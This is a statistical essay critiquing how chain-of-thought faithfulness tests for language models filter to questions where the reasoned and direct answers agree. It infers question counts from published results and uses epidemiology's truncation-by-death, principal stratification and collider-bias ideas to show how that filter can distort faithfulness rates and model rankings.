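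They suggest that future work could avoid the filter by ensuring that models that reason after unlearning are "highly consistent in their changed predictions". They don't specify a procedure, but one could sample several new chains and count a change only if most of them lead to the same new answer. The disagreeing questions would then get scores, but these would mean something slightly different, because unlearning could change the reasoned answer by altering which chain the model writes, as well as by removing knowledge it uses to answer.

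The test needs the direct answer and the chain to share reasoning, as a case where the answers differ shows. Suppose the model answers C, a business trip, when asked directly, but D after a chain about rest and health. If unlearning the sentence about rest changes the direct answer from C to A, researchers have some evidence about how the model reached C, but little about whether the chain led it to D. Counting that change as a pass would be arbitrary, so excluding questions where the answers differ is justified on this version of the test.

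The same gap exists to some degree when the answers agree. The test shows whether the model uses the information in the chain when it answers directly, without having written the chain. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how closely the chain matches the beliefs behind the direct answer. Concluding that the chain is also a faithful account of the reasoned answer requires a further inference, which is supported only by the agreement between the two answers.

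Agreement is weak evidence for that inference, since the model may also reach the same answer in two different ways or by luck. Luck could even raise the filtered rate. If a model guesses D both times, its preference for D is probably slight, and training on almost any sentence might change it. The chain would then pass the test even though the model had no reasoning for it to describe. Separate results for questions the model answered with low confidence would show how often this happens, but neither Tutek and colleagues nor Mitsuhashi and colleagues report them.

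Disagreement between the reasoned and direct answers is stronger evidence of different reasoning than agreement is of shared reasoning, but neither is conclusive. When a model is almost evenly divided between options C and D, its two answers can differ even though it considered the same facts both times.

The inference probably holds better for some kinds of model than for others. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that on analytical and commonsense problems, instruction-tuned models often use their chains post hoc, while distilled reasoning models, which learn from reasoning written by another model, rely heavily on theirs. A model that uses its chain post hoc may well reach both answers by the same internal process, as the argument for the filter requires, and the unlearning test can then check whether the chain describes that process. A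 distilled model's direct answer is more likely to come from a different process than its reasoned answer, even when the two match. All four models in Tutek and colleagues' experiments are instruction-tuned, so the filter is easier to defend for them than it would be for distilled models.

### How many questions the filter removes

Tutek and colleagues do not state how many questions passed the filter, but most of these counts can be worked out from their percentages. They took 250 questions from each dataset (248 for Sports) and set aside 20 to measure specificity, leaving 230 (228 for Sports). For each model and dataset, the unlearning rate and the mistake rate share a denominator, so each rate must equal a whole number of chains divided by it.

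For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, 192 is the only denominator up to 230 that produces both 39.58% and 16.15%, so 76 chains passed the unlearning test and 31 passed the mistake test. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, the denominator is 177, with 114 chains passing the unlearning test and 55 passing the mistake test.

Some pairs of percentages fit more than one denominator, and the models' accuracy helps to choose between them. Mistral-7B's results on ARC-Challenge fit either 95 or 190 questions. It answered 71% of the 230 questions correctly when answering directly and 77% after reasoning, so its two answers must have agreed on at least 48% of them, or 111 questions, which rules out 95. The table gives the resulting counts, which are inferred from rounded percentages, not published.

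| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 192 (83%) | 194 (84%) | 174 (76%) | 186 (81%) or 124 (54%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 177 (77%) | 172 (75%) | 168 (74%) | 176 (77%) |
| Mistral-7B | 190 (83%) | 185 (80%) | 190 (83%) | no common denominator |
| Phi-3-mini | 210 (91%) | 156 to 208 (68–90%) | 163 (71%) | 189 (82%) |

In 13 of the 16 cells, only one denominator fits, and agreement in those cells ranges from 71% to 91%. For Phi-3 on OpenBookQA, the denominator could be any of five multiples of 13. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, a denominator of 193 fits the unlearning rate and 192 fits the mistake rate, so one count may be missing a chain. The published accuracies for that cell, and for LLaMA-3-8B on Sports and StrategyQA, do not correspond to whole numbers out of 228 or 230. The totals in these three cells may have been different, so their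 agreement shares are less certain.

The two datasets with yes-or-no answers allow a check on the count of removed questions. If the direct and reasoned answers to such a question differ, exactly one is right, so the chain has either corrected the answer or spoiled it. On Sports, Phi-3 gave 139 right answers directly and 180 after reasoning, a gain of 41, and the filter removed 65 questions. The chain must therefore have corrected 53 answers and spoiled 12. A wrong count would produce fractions about half the time, but the calculation produces whole numbers in all five cells where the accuracies and the count are clear enough to try it.

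Across those five cells, the filter removed 258 chains, 173 of which (67%) had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most of the excluded chains therefore helped the model, at least on these two datasets. These counts don't show whether the chains described the model's reasoning accurately, but the filter removes many of the cases in which writing a chain visibly changed the model's answer.

### The comparison with mistake insertion

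Tutek and colleagues found that the unlearning rate exceeded the mistake rate by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 16 cells. The mistake rate was higher by more than one point in two cells, and the rates differed by no more than one point in the other two. They suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. However, they ran both tests only on agreeing questions, which complicates the comparison.

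The mistake test does not need to be restricted to questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree, since it doesn't use the direct answer. Using the same questions for both tests makes the comparison fair in one respect, because neither is run on an easier set. But it also removes from the mistake test every question on which writing a chain of thought changed the model's answer. The chain seems to have had the most influence on those questions, and a mistake in it might be most likely to change the answer again there. If so, the filter lowers the rate at which mistakes change the answer and makes the unlearning test look better by comparison.

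Wan and colleagues found that models follow a conflicting chain more readily when their own belief is weak, which gives this objection some support. But a chain strong enough to change the model's answer may contain several sentences that support the new one, and a mistake in one of them might not matter. Tutek and colleagues report no mistake rates for the excluded questions, so their paper does not test the objection. A test would be cheap, since they spent only about $5 to have GPT-4o-mini write the mistakes for all their experiments.

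The excluded questions could change which test scores higher if they outnumber the gap between the two tests. On Sports, 88 of Phi-3's chains passed the unlearning test and 85 passed the mistake test, a difference of three, while the filter removed 65 questions. On OpenBookQA, 86 of LLaMA-3-8B's 194 chains passed the unlearning test and 35 passed the mistake test, while the filter removed 36 questions. Including those 36 could not change which test scored higher, because the gap is 51 chains, but the pass rate on the mistake test over all 230 questions remains unknown.

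The way Tutek and colleagues inserted mistakes may also have kept the rate down. One StrategyQA question asks whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. LLaMA-3-8B first wrote that he is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at maths. GPT-4o-mini changed this to a sentence stating that he is a talented mathematician, which doesn't necessarily make him good at rapping. Tutek and colleagues replaced the original sentence with this one and asked for an answer. The rest of the chain still described his lyrics as focused on storytelling and wordplay rather than mathematics, which supported the original answer.

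In the version Sun and colleagues describe, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, so the mistake can affect the later steps. The unlearning test gives each step five rounds of training to change the answer. Each round builds on the previous ones, so they are not independent chances, but five rounds still make a pass more likely than one would. These differences affect the comparison even on agreeing questions.

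### Later uses of the unlearning test

At least three later studies have used the test. Zaman and Srivastava explicitly apply the filter. Mitsuhashi and colleagues explain the assumption behind it but don't say whether they excluded disagreeing questions. They probably did, because their rates for LLaMA-3-8B don't correspond to a whole number of chains out of 230 (228 for Sports).

Sun and colleagues follow Tutek and colleagues' procedure down to the training settings, but their description does not mention the filter. When they calculated margins of error, they resampled all 500 test questions for every metric, including the parametric one. This suggests but doesn't prove that they kept disagreeing questions.

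The difference would affect more than the denominator for Sun and colleagues, because they also used the scores to train models. They sampled 40 chains for each question and taught the model to prefer the one with the highest score. Chains for the same question can end in different answers, so only some may agree with the direct answer. If they read direct answers without a filter, a chain that argued for C could earn a high score because unlearning its steps changed the model's direct answer from D. Training would then favour that chain, even though its score would be no evidence of how the model reached C.

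## How far the filtered rate can lie from the rate over all questions

The agreement filter removed 38 of the 230 ARC-Challenge questions that Tutek and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B, if the counts inferred from their percentages are right. How much including those questions could change the rate depends partly on what a score for them would mean. Unlike some faithfulness measures, the unlearning test does not have a clear meaning on every question, at least in the form that uses direct answers.

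### Questions without a meaningful score

Where the reasoned and direct answers to a question differ, a pass or fail on the unlearning test is little evidence about the reasoned answer. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they study quality of life a year after treatment, because patients who die within the year have no quality of life to measure. They call this *truncation by death*, and *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes it from censoring, in which an outcome exists but nobody has recorded it.

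The 38 excluded questions have either undefined or unmeasured faithfulness values, depending on what the researcher wants to know. Scores on the unlearning test are undefined for these questions, so that test has no rate over all questions. But the model wrote a chain of thought for each one, and that chain either matched the process behind the reasoned answer or did not. For faithfulness in this wider sense, the values exist, and a different test might recover them.

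*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses an invented drug trial to show how truncation by death can mislead. The table gives average quality of life for four kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Share | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Survives only if treated | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Survives only if untreated | 20% | dead | 800 |
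| Dies either way | 20% | dead | dead |

In a large randomised trial, the treated survivors would average 700, because a third of them score 900 and two thirds score 600. The untreated survivors would average 750. The drug would appear to lower quality of life by 50 points, yet it adds 200 points for patients who would survive with or without it, the only ones whose quality of life can be compared in both cases. The comparison between survivors fails because the drug affects who survives, so the two groups contain different kinds of people.

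Comparing two models' filtered rates has the same weakness. Each model's rate covers only the questions where its own reasoned and direct answers agree, so a difference between the rates may come from the questions rather than the chains of thought.

Giving the missing outcomes a value does not solve the problem. Rubin considers a version with four groups of equal size, in which the dead have a quality of life of 0. The average effect is then (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0, so the drug seems useless. He objects that this "conflates facts with value judgments", since the result depends on how bad one considers death to be. Similarly, if a researcher counted all 38 excluded chains as unfaithful, LLaMA-3-8B's rate on the unlearning test would fall from 40% (76 of 192) to 33% (76 of 230), but only because of that choice.

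### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed *principal stratification* as a general method for such problems. It groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, so each row of the table above is one *principal stratum*. The treatment a patient receives doesn't change their stratum, because the stratum is defined by the outcomes under both treatments. Comparing treated and untreated patients within a stratum therefore compares patients of the same type. The effect among those who would survive either way, 200 points in the example, is called the *survivor average causal effect*.

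However, nobody can tell which patients belong to that stratum, since each patient receives only one of the treatments. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that randomisation reveals the survival rate under each treatment but not how the two outcomes combine in the same people. In Rubin's example, 60% survive if treated and 40% if untreated, so anywhere from 0% to 40% could be people who would survive either way. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that when such a stratum is small or empty, it may be unclear how effects within it should inform decisions.

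In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) accepts that a stratum, such as patients who would survive regardless of treatment, can be the real subject of a study. He objects to researchers who study a stratum only because the framework allows it, since he thinks a framework should serve the research question, not alter it. Suppose someone asks how a grandfather's income affects a child's education other than through the father's education. An analysis by principal strata would cover only the families in which that income made no difference to the father's education, which is not what the person asked.

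Several papers replied to Pearl's challenge. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, defended using strata to study how vaccines affect people who become infected anyway. They conceded that another of their measures, for judging whether an immune response predicts protection, applied only to the setting of a particular trial and was not of ultimate interest. They still found it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early trials. Egleston (2011), in *Response to Pearl's Comments on Principal Stratification*, reported that strata had simplified a difficult analysis of how a stop-smoking programme reduced withdrawal symptoms.

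Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, went further than Pearl and argued that a stratum is meaningful only if measurable facts about a person determine, before treatment, how that person would respond to each option. If the response is partly random, it makes no sense to ask which stratum the person is in. They also thought it unhelpful to report an effect for people who would survive whichever treatment they received, because a doctor choosing a treatment cannot identify them.

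The dispute continued at a panel published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had made principal stratification the primary analysis of a landmark trial, and that he was uncomfortable with advice to avoid it altogether.

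### A model can answer both ways

Much of this criticism concerns not knowing which stratum a patient belongs to. But answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights, so a researcher can ask the same question with and without a chain of thought and record whether the two answers agree.

Under greedy decoding with fixed prompts, the model and the question determine in advance whether the answers agree, which is close to what Dawid and Didelez require. Sampled decoding is more like the random responses they describe, but a researcher can sample both answers many times to estimate how likely they are to agree, which isn't possible for a patient in a trial.

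Observing agreement also makes a fairer comparison between models possible. Rubin insists that a causal effect compare outcomes on a common set of units. For two models, that set would be the questions on which each model's reasoned and direct answers agree. On ARC-Challenge, 192 questions passed the filter for LLaMA-3-8B and 177 for Llama-3.2-3B. If both models faced the same 230 questions, at least 139 passed for both, since 192 + 177 − 230 = 139. Comparing the models on that shared set would rule out different question selection as the explanation for a difference in their rates. Tutek and colleagues do not report this comparison, but their results for individual questions would be enough to make it.

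### Agreeing questions as the target

One can reasonably treat the questions where reasoned and direct answers agree as the proper target of the unlearning test. When a model can reach its answer without writing anything, a researcher may want to know whether its chain of thought states the knowledge the direct answer depends on. That question is clear, the test addresses it, and the researcher can list the items it covers. The disagreeing questions are outside its scope, just as patients who have died are outside a study of survivors' quality of life. Tutek and colleagues state the restriction beside their results, so a careful reader can see which population the figures describe.

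Pearl's criticism still applies if the method determined the choice of population. Tutek and colleagues say their score is for deciding whether a model's chain is faithful, and they do not limit that purpose to questions where the reasoned and direct answers agree. They seem to have wanted an answer for all chains but accepted rates that give only a partial one, because the test required agreement.

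A further objection is that the filtered rate covers different questions for different models. On ARC-Challenge, the agreeing group contained 192 questions for LLaMA-3-8B and 210 for Phi-3. The group can also change with the prompt, as Cox and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 3B imply, and from one run to the next under sampled decoding.

*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that the group who would survive under either treatment can change during a long medical study, so effects measured at different times may describe different people. A developer who tracks a filtered rate across successive models could likewise be comparing different sets of questions, because the set where reasoned and direct answers agree will probably grow as direct answers improve.

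The agreeing group can still be a useful target despite these objections, but a filtered rate needs a fuller description than "questions with agreement". The description should include the model, both prompts, the decoding method and, ideally, the list of questions.

### The size of the gap

Other measures are defined for every question. The mistake test is one, since it never uses the direct answer. Such a measure has a rate over all questions even when researchers have published only the filtered rate, and simple algebra gives the difference between the two.

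Let *a* be the share of questions with agreement, *F* the filtered rate and *D* the rate among the disagreeing questions. The all-items rate is an average of *F* and *D*, weighted by the size of each group:

*All-items rate* = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *D*

The *selection gap* is the filtered rate minus the all-items rate. Subtracting the expression above from *F* gives:

*Selection gap* = *F* − *a* × *F* − (1 − *a*) × *D* = (1 − *a*) × (*F* − *D*)

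The gap between the filtered rate and the rate over all questions equals the share of questions removed times the difference in rate between the kept and removed questions. It is zero if the filter removes nothing or if both groups have the same rate. When the reasoned and direct answers agree on 192 of 230 questions, the filter removes 16.5% of the questions, so a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups produces a gap of about 1.65 points.

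LLaMA-3-8B passed the mistake test on 31 of the 192 agreeing questions, or 16.1%. If it had passed on 10 of the 38 excluded questions, or 26.3%, its rate over all 230 questions would have been 41 of 230, or 17.8%. The filtered rate would then be about 1.7 percentage points below the rate over all questions.

The next table applies the formula to three of the agreement shares inferred from Tutek and colleagues' results. The differences between the groups are hypothetical, and the last three columns give the size of the gap in percentage points.

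| Model and dataset | Questions removed | 10-point difference | 30-point difference | 50-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, ARC-Challenge | 20 of 230 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 38 of 230 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Phi-3, Sports | 65 of 228 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 14.3 |

At these agreement shares, a modest difference between the groups creates only a small gap between the filtered rate and the rate over all questions. A gap of more than 5 points requires either a low agreement share or a large difference between the groups. A large difference is plausible because the filter separates questions by whether the answer changed when the model wrote a chain of thought, which is closely related to what many faithfulness tests measure.

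The same gap can be written as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let *Y* be 1 for a chain scored faithful and 0 otherwise, and let *G* be 1 for a question with agreement and 0 otherwise. The covariance of *Y* and *G* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product *YG* is 1 only for faithful chains on agreeing questions, so its average is *a* × *F*. The average of *Y* is the all-items rate and the average of *G* is *a*. This gives:

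*Cov(Y, G)* = *a* × *F* − *a* × *all-items rate* = *a* × *selection gap*

*Selection gap* = *Cov(Y, G)* ÷ *P(G = 1)*

Here *P(G = 1)* is the same as *a*. Pan and Pan prove this identity for a filter on correct answers, and they measured gaps of 1.6 to 7.4 points with that filter. They note that the identity needs no assumptions about how the model works. The proof does not depend on what the filter selects, so it also holds for a filter on agreement.

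When answers are sampled, the covariance must be calculated from individual chains, not from averages for each question. Suppose that a model's direct answer to every question is D, that half its sampled chains for each question argue for C and half for D, and that its reasoned answer always follows the chain. A mistake in a chain for C always makes the model answer D instead, so the chain passes the mistake test. A mistake in a chain for D changes nothing, so the chain fails. The chains that agree with the direct answer are therefore exactly the ones that fail, and the filtered rate is 0% while the all-items rate is 50%. Question averages hide this gap because every question has a 50% chance of agreement and a 50% chance of a pass, which makes the covariance between those averages zero. Pan and Pan give a similar warning about correctness, because the quality of a chain can affect both whether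 the answer is right and how the model responds to an edit.

### The direction of the gap

The formula gives a positive gap when the agreeing questions have a higher rate than the disagreeing ones, and a negative gap when they have a lower rate. The sign depends on how a study defines faithfulness.

On one definition, reasoning is faithful if it changed the answer. Taken strictly, every disagreeing question then counts as faithful and every agreeing question as unfaithful. With 192 of 230 questions agreeing, the filtered rate would be 0% and the all-items rate 16.5%. A looser version would also count chains that produced an answer the model could have reached without them. If 40% of the agreeing chains qualified, the all-items rate would be about 50%, and the filtered rate of 40% would be 10 points too low. However the agreeing chains score, the filter cannot raise the rate on this definition,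 because the disagreeing questions already score 100%. (Some disagreements come from random sampling and have nothing to do with the reasoning, so a careful study would not count all of them as faithful.)

On another definition, reasoning is faithful if the final answer follows from the chain. The filtered rate may well be higher than the rate over all questions under this definition, because the filter tends to keep questions on which the model has a strong initial belief, and Wan and colleagues found that models follow their own chains more reliably on such questions.

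The two answers can also agree because the model ignored its chain. Suppose a model's direct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and its chain supports "no". If the model follows the chain, its two answers differ and the filter removes the question. If it ignores the chain and answers "yes", the answers agree and the filter keeps the question. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 yes-or-no questions.

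| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain supports direct answer; model follows chain (agreement) | 76 | 80 |
| Chain supports direct answer; model ignores chain (disagreement) | 4 | 0 |
| Chain opposes direct answer; model follows chain (disagreement) | 16 | 10 |
| Chain opposes direct answer; model ignores chain (agreement) | 4 | 10 |
| Filtered rate | 76 of 80 (95%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| All-items rate | 92 of 100 (92%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
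| Selection gap | +3 points | −1 point |

In the second case, the model ignores its chain only when the chain opposes its direct answer, and the filter keeps all ten of those failures. The belief-strength results make a positive gap more likely but do not guarantee one. Counting the four kinds of question would show whether the gap is positive for a given model. The count requires only the direct answers, the reasoned answers and a judgement of which option each chain supports.

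So the same filter on the same questions can make a model look less faithful under one definition and more faithful under another. A general correction, such as subtracting a few points from every filtered rate, would shift some measures in the wrong direction.

### Changes in the ranking of models

Readers often use faithfulness rates to compare models. A gap between the filtered rate and the rate over all questions matters less for these comparisons if it is about the same for every model, but it can vary because models differ in how often their reasoned and direct answers agree. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions.

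| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with agreement | 90 | 60 |
| Faithful chains among them | 36 (40%) | 27 (45%) |
| Questions without agreement | 10 | 40 |
| Faithful chains among them | 1 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| Faithful chains among all 100 | 37 (37%) | 35 (35%) |

Model B has the higher filtered rate, 45% against 40%, but model A has the higher all-items rate, 37% against 35%. B's chains are faithful more often on both agreeing and disagreeing questions, so this is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The reversal occurs because both models' chains are faithful more often on agreeing questions, and A has 90 of those while B has 60.

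It isn't obvious which model should be called more faithful. Someone who reads every chain a model writes on questions like these will find more faithful ones from A. But B does better when the models are compared only where each one's reasoned and direct answers agree, or only where they differ.

A general condition for such a swap uses odds, the number of faithful chains divided by the number of unfaithful ones. Filtering multiplies a model's odds by a ratio:

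*Filtered odds* = *all-items odds* × (share of faithful chains with agreement ÷ share of unfaithful chains with agreement)

For model A, the reasoned and direct answers agree for 36 of 37 faithful chains and 54 of 63 unfaithful ones, so filtering on agreement multiplies the odds that a chain is faithful by about 1.14. For model B, they agree for 27 of 35 faithful chains and 33 of 65 unfaithful ones, so filtering multiplies the odds by about 1.52. B's odds relative to A's therefore rise by a factor of about 1.34 (1.52 ÷ 1.14). Over all questions, A's odds are only 1.09 times B's (37 ÷ 63 against 35 ÷ 65), so filtering moves B ahead of A.

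Pan and Pan derive a condition of this form for a correctness filter and give a more extreme example with invented settings. Filtering raises one model's rate from 45% to 50.4% and lowers the other's from 70% to 30.8%, which reverses their order. The example requires models that often reach correct answers by a shortcut instead of through their written reasoning, and Pan and Pan detected no such shortcuts in their main experiments. The agreement filter can reverse the order of two models without shortcuts, as it does for models A and B.

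At least one published ranking is close enough that including the excluded questions could reverse it. On the mistake test for ARC-Challenge, the inferred counts are 60 passes out of 190 for Mistral-7B (31.6%) and 55 out of 177 for Llama-3.2-3B (31.1%). The filter removed 40 questions for Mistral-7B and 53 for Llama-3.2-3B. If both models' excluded chains passed at the same rate, and that rate was above about 38%, Llama-3.2-3B would rank higher. For example, if 18 of Mistral-7B's 40 and 24 of Llama-3.2-3B's 53 passed, the rates over all questions would be 33.9% and 34.3%.

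A difference of half a point on fewer than 200 questions is too small to establish a ranking, even without the filter. The evidence that LLaMA-3-8B ranks lower on the same test is much stronger. It passed on 31 of 192 questions, and the filter removed 38. If the two models' excluded chains passed at the same rate, LLaMA-3-8B would still rank below Mistral-7B, whatever that rate was.

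## Collider bias and selection bias without a collider

The gap between the filtered rate and the rate over all questions depends on how differently the kept and removed questions score. Researchers also use faithfulness scores to look for patterns, such as whether chains are more faithful when the answer is right or when the model is larger. Filtering can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the full set of questions or hide one that does, a problem epidemiologists have known about since the 1940s.

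### Berkson's hospital patients

In the 1940s, some doctors removed the gall bladder to treat diabetes because they believed that diabetes and gall-bladder disease were connected. Joseph Berkson, who led medical statistics at the Mayo Clinic, warned that hospital records could not show whether they were. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946), he imagined a population in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have an inflamed gall bladder, and neither condition makes the other more likely.

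In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version with a million people. Someone with neither condition has a 1% chance of being in hospital, and someone with only one has a 5% chance. The conditions lead to admission independently, so the chance for someone with both is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

| | People | Chance of admission | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
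| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Inflamed gall bladder only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of people have an inflamed gall bladder, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, the figure is 5.7% for patients with diabetes (29 of 514) and 13.4% for those without (1,485 of 11,088). Diabetes therefore appears to protect against gall-bladder disease, although neither affects the other. The difference arises because diabetes may be what brought a patient to hospital, while patients without it must be there for some other reason, and an inflamed gall bladder is a fairly likely one.

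Hospital admission is a *collider* in this example, a variable that two other variables both cause. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the two causes collide at it. Selecting on a collider links its causes, so knowing one helps you predict the other. The lecture notes *Covariates* give an example from Elwert and Winship (2014), in which talent and beauty are unrelated but both lead to success in Hollywood. Among successful actors, anyone without talent must be beautiful, so the two qualities appear negatively correlated.

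### Where associations come from

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, list three causal structures that make two variables associated. One may cause the other. They may share a cause, as when smoking leads people both to carry matches and to develop lung cancer. Or the researcher may have selected on something that both affect. Hernán and colleagues propose keeping the term "selection bias" for errors of this third kind and show that it covers many problems epidemiologists had named separately, including those caused by volunteers and by patients who drop out of a study.

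Selection can bias the association between two variables if it depends on each variable or on a cause of each. Selecting on a consequence of the collider has the same effect. For example, a researcher may download a published set of scored chains and apply no agreement filter, but if the publisher scored only questions where the reasoned and direct answers agreed, the sample is still selected on agreement. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because it is not due to chance.

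A causal diagram shows that selection may link two variables but not whether the link will be positive or negative, which depends on how the causes combine. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, either of two factors is enough to cause death in susceptible people. Among those who died, people without one factor are more likely to have had the other, so the link is negative. If death instead requires both factors, the link among the dead is positive.

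Arithmetic gives the sign and size in any particular case. The *odds ratio* measures the association between two yes-or-no variables. It is the number of cases with both, times the number with neither, divided by the product of the numbers with only one. A value of 1 means no association. Since the number selected from each group is its size times its chance of selection, the chances can be separated out:

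*Odds ratio among the selected* = *odds ratio in the population* × (*p*₁₁ × *p*₀₀) ÷ (*p*₁₀ × *p*₀₁)

Here *p*₁₁ is the chance of selection for cases with both properties, *p*₀₀ for cases with neither, and *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ for cases with only the first or only the second. In Downey's example, the odds ratio in the population is 1 and the multiplier is (0.0975 × 0.01) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05), so the odds ratio among patients is 0.39. Nguyen (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, derives more general conditions for the sign of the bias.

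Survey data show that the multiplier can be above or below 1. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, used household interviews with 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06 among everyone interviewed and 4.06 among those who had been in hospital. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.89 and 0.37. People with both conditions in the first pair were far more likely than the others to have been in hospital (29%, against 7% to 10%), while people with both in the second pair were less likely to have been there than those with only one (8%, against 15% and 21%). The hospital figures are imprecise because only five hospital patients had both conditions in the first pair and only one had both in the second.

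### A causal diagram for agreement

Agreement between the reasoned and direct answers is also a collider. Let *R* be whether the model relies on its written reasoning for the reasoned answer, and *S* whether it can work out the same answer silently. Both *R* and *S* have arrows to agreement. If the model relies on its written reasoning, that reasoning can lead it to a different answer, which makes agreement less likely. If it can work out the answer silently, it will usually give that answer both times.

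Question difficulty has arrows to *R*, *S* and agreement. A model is less likely to solve a hard question silently and probably more likely to depend on the chain. A hard question can also leave the model nearly undecided between two options, so that its reasoned and direct answers differ by chance. Researchers measure the faithfulness score, which has an arrow from *R*, and accuracy, which has an arrow from *S*.

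*R* and *S* are separate properties. Cox and colleagues' anachronism results suggest that a model can follow a chain of thought it didn't need.

Suppose a test set has 4,000 questions, and *R* and *S* are independent and each true for half of them. When neither is true, the model falls back on something else, such as a tendency to pick one answer letter, and usually gives the same answer both times.

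| | Questions | Chance of agreement | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the chain and could do without it (*R* and *S*) | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Relies on the chain and could not do without it (*R* only) | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| Ignores the chain and can solve the question silently (*S* only) | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Ignores the chain and cannot solve the question silently (neither) | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |

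The filter keeps 3,100 questions. The model relies on its chain for 1,250 of them, or about 40%, down from 50% in the full set. *S* holds for 950 of those 1,250 questions (76%) and 950 of the other 1,850 (51%), whereas in the full set it holds for 50% of each group. By the formula, the filter multiplies the odds ratio by (0.95 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95) = 3.

Among the questions that remain, relying on the chain is positively linked to being able to solve the question without it, whereas Berkson's link was negative. This is because reasoned and direct answers disagree mostly when the model relies on the chain and could not have solved the question without it, and the filter removes most of those questions. If the model relied on the chain for a remaining question, it could probably have solved that question without it.

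Actual tests infer *R* indirectly. If a test passes 80% of the chains that the model relies on and 20% of the others, whether or not the reasoned and direct answers agree, the pass rate is 50% on all items and about 44% on the filtered items. The test's errors shrink the distortion from ten percentage points to six, but they also make the test worse at distinguishing the two kinds of chain.

### Patterns that the filter creates or hides

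A researcher might use the agreeing questions to ask whether the model is more accurate when it relies on its chain. Suppose that it is right on 90% of the questions it can solve silently and 50% of the others, regardless of whether it relies on the chain or its answers agree. Over all 4,000 questions, its accuracy is then 70% whether or not it relies on the chain. Among the agreeing questions, its accuracy is 80% when it relies on the chain and 71% when it does not. The researcher would find that faithful reasoning goes with better answers, but only because of the filter.

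Comparisons between models can be biased in the same way, because a model's general ability affects *S*. In the next invented case, two models each rely on their chains for half of 800 questions. The weaker model can solve a quarter of the questions silently and the stronger three quarters, independently of reliance. The chances of agreement are the same as in the previous table.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
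|---|---|---|
| Agreeing questions | 550 of 800 (69%) | 690 of 800 (86%) |
| Relies on the chain, all questions | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Relies on the chain, agreeing questions | 185 of 550 (34%) | 315 of 690 (46%) |

The filtered rates differ by 12 points although the models rely on their chains equally often. The filter keeps more of the questions on which the stronger model relies on its chain, because that model could have solved more of them without it. This wrongly makes the stronger model seem more faithful. If agreement were used as a score instead, as in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, the stronger model would wrongly seem less faithful, because its two answers agree more often.

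The same applies to comparisons between types of reasoning step. Chains that contain a long calculation will tend to pass the filter only if the model could have done the calculation without writing it out. If steps with calculations then seem more or less important than steps that recall facts, the difference may come from which chains passed.

The filter can also hide a real association. Difficulty probably makes *R* more likely and *S* less likely, so the two are unlikely to be independent, as the example assumed they were. Suppose the model relies on its chain for 2,000 of the 4,000 questions and can solve 500 of those silently (25%), compared with 1,000 of the other 2,000 (50%). With the same chances of agreement, the filter keeps 925 questions where the model relies on its chain, 475 of which it can solve silently, and 1,850 others, 950 of which it can solve silently. Both shares are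 now 51%. In the full set, the model tends to rely on its chain where it needs to, as one would hope, but this pattern disappears among the agreeing questions.

### Distorted rates and distorted associations

Epidemiologists have long accepted that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong *prevalence*, the share of people with a condition. In Downey's hospital, 13% of patients have an inflamed gall bladder, against 3% of the population. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that such a sample can also give the wrong associations, contrary to what many researchers assume, because selection can act as a collider.

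According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, descriptive epidemiologists traditionally used "selection bias" for errors in drawing a representative sample, while in causal research the term refers more specifically to a type of collider bias.

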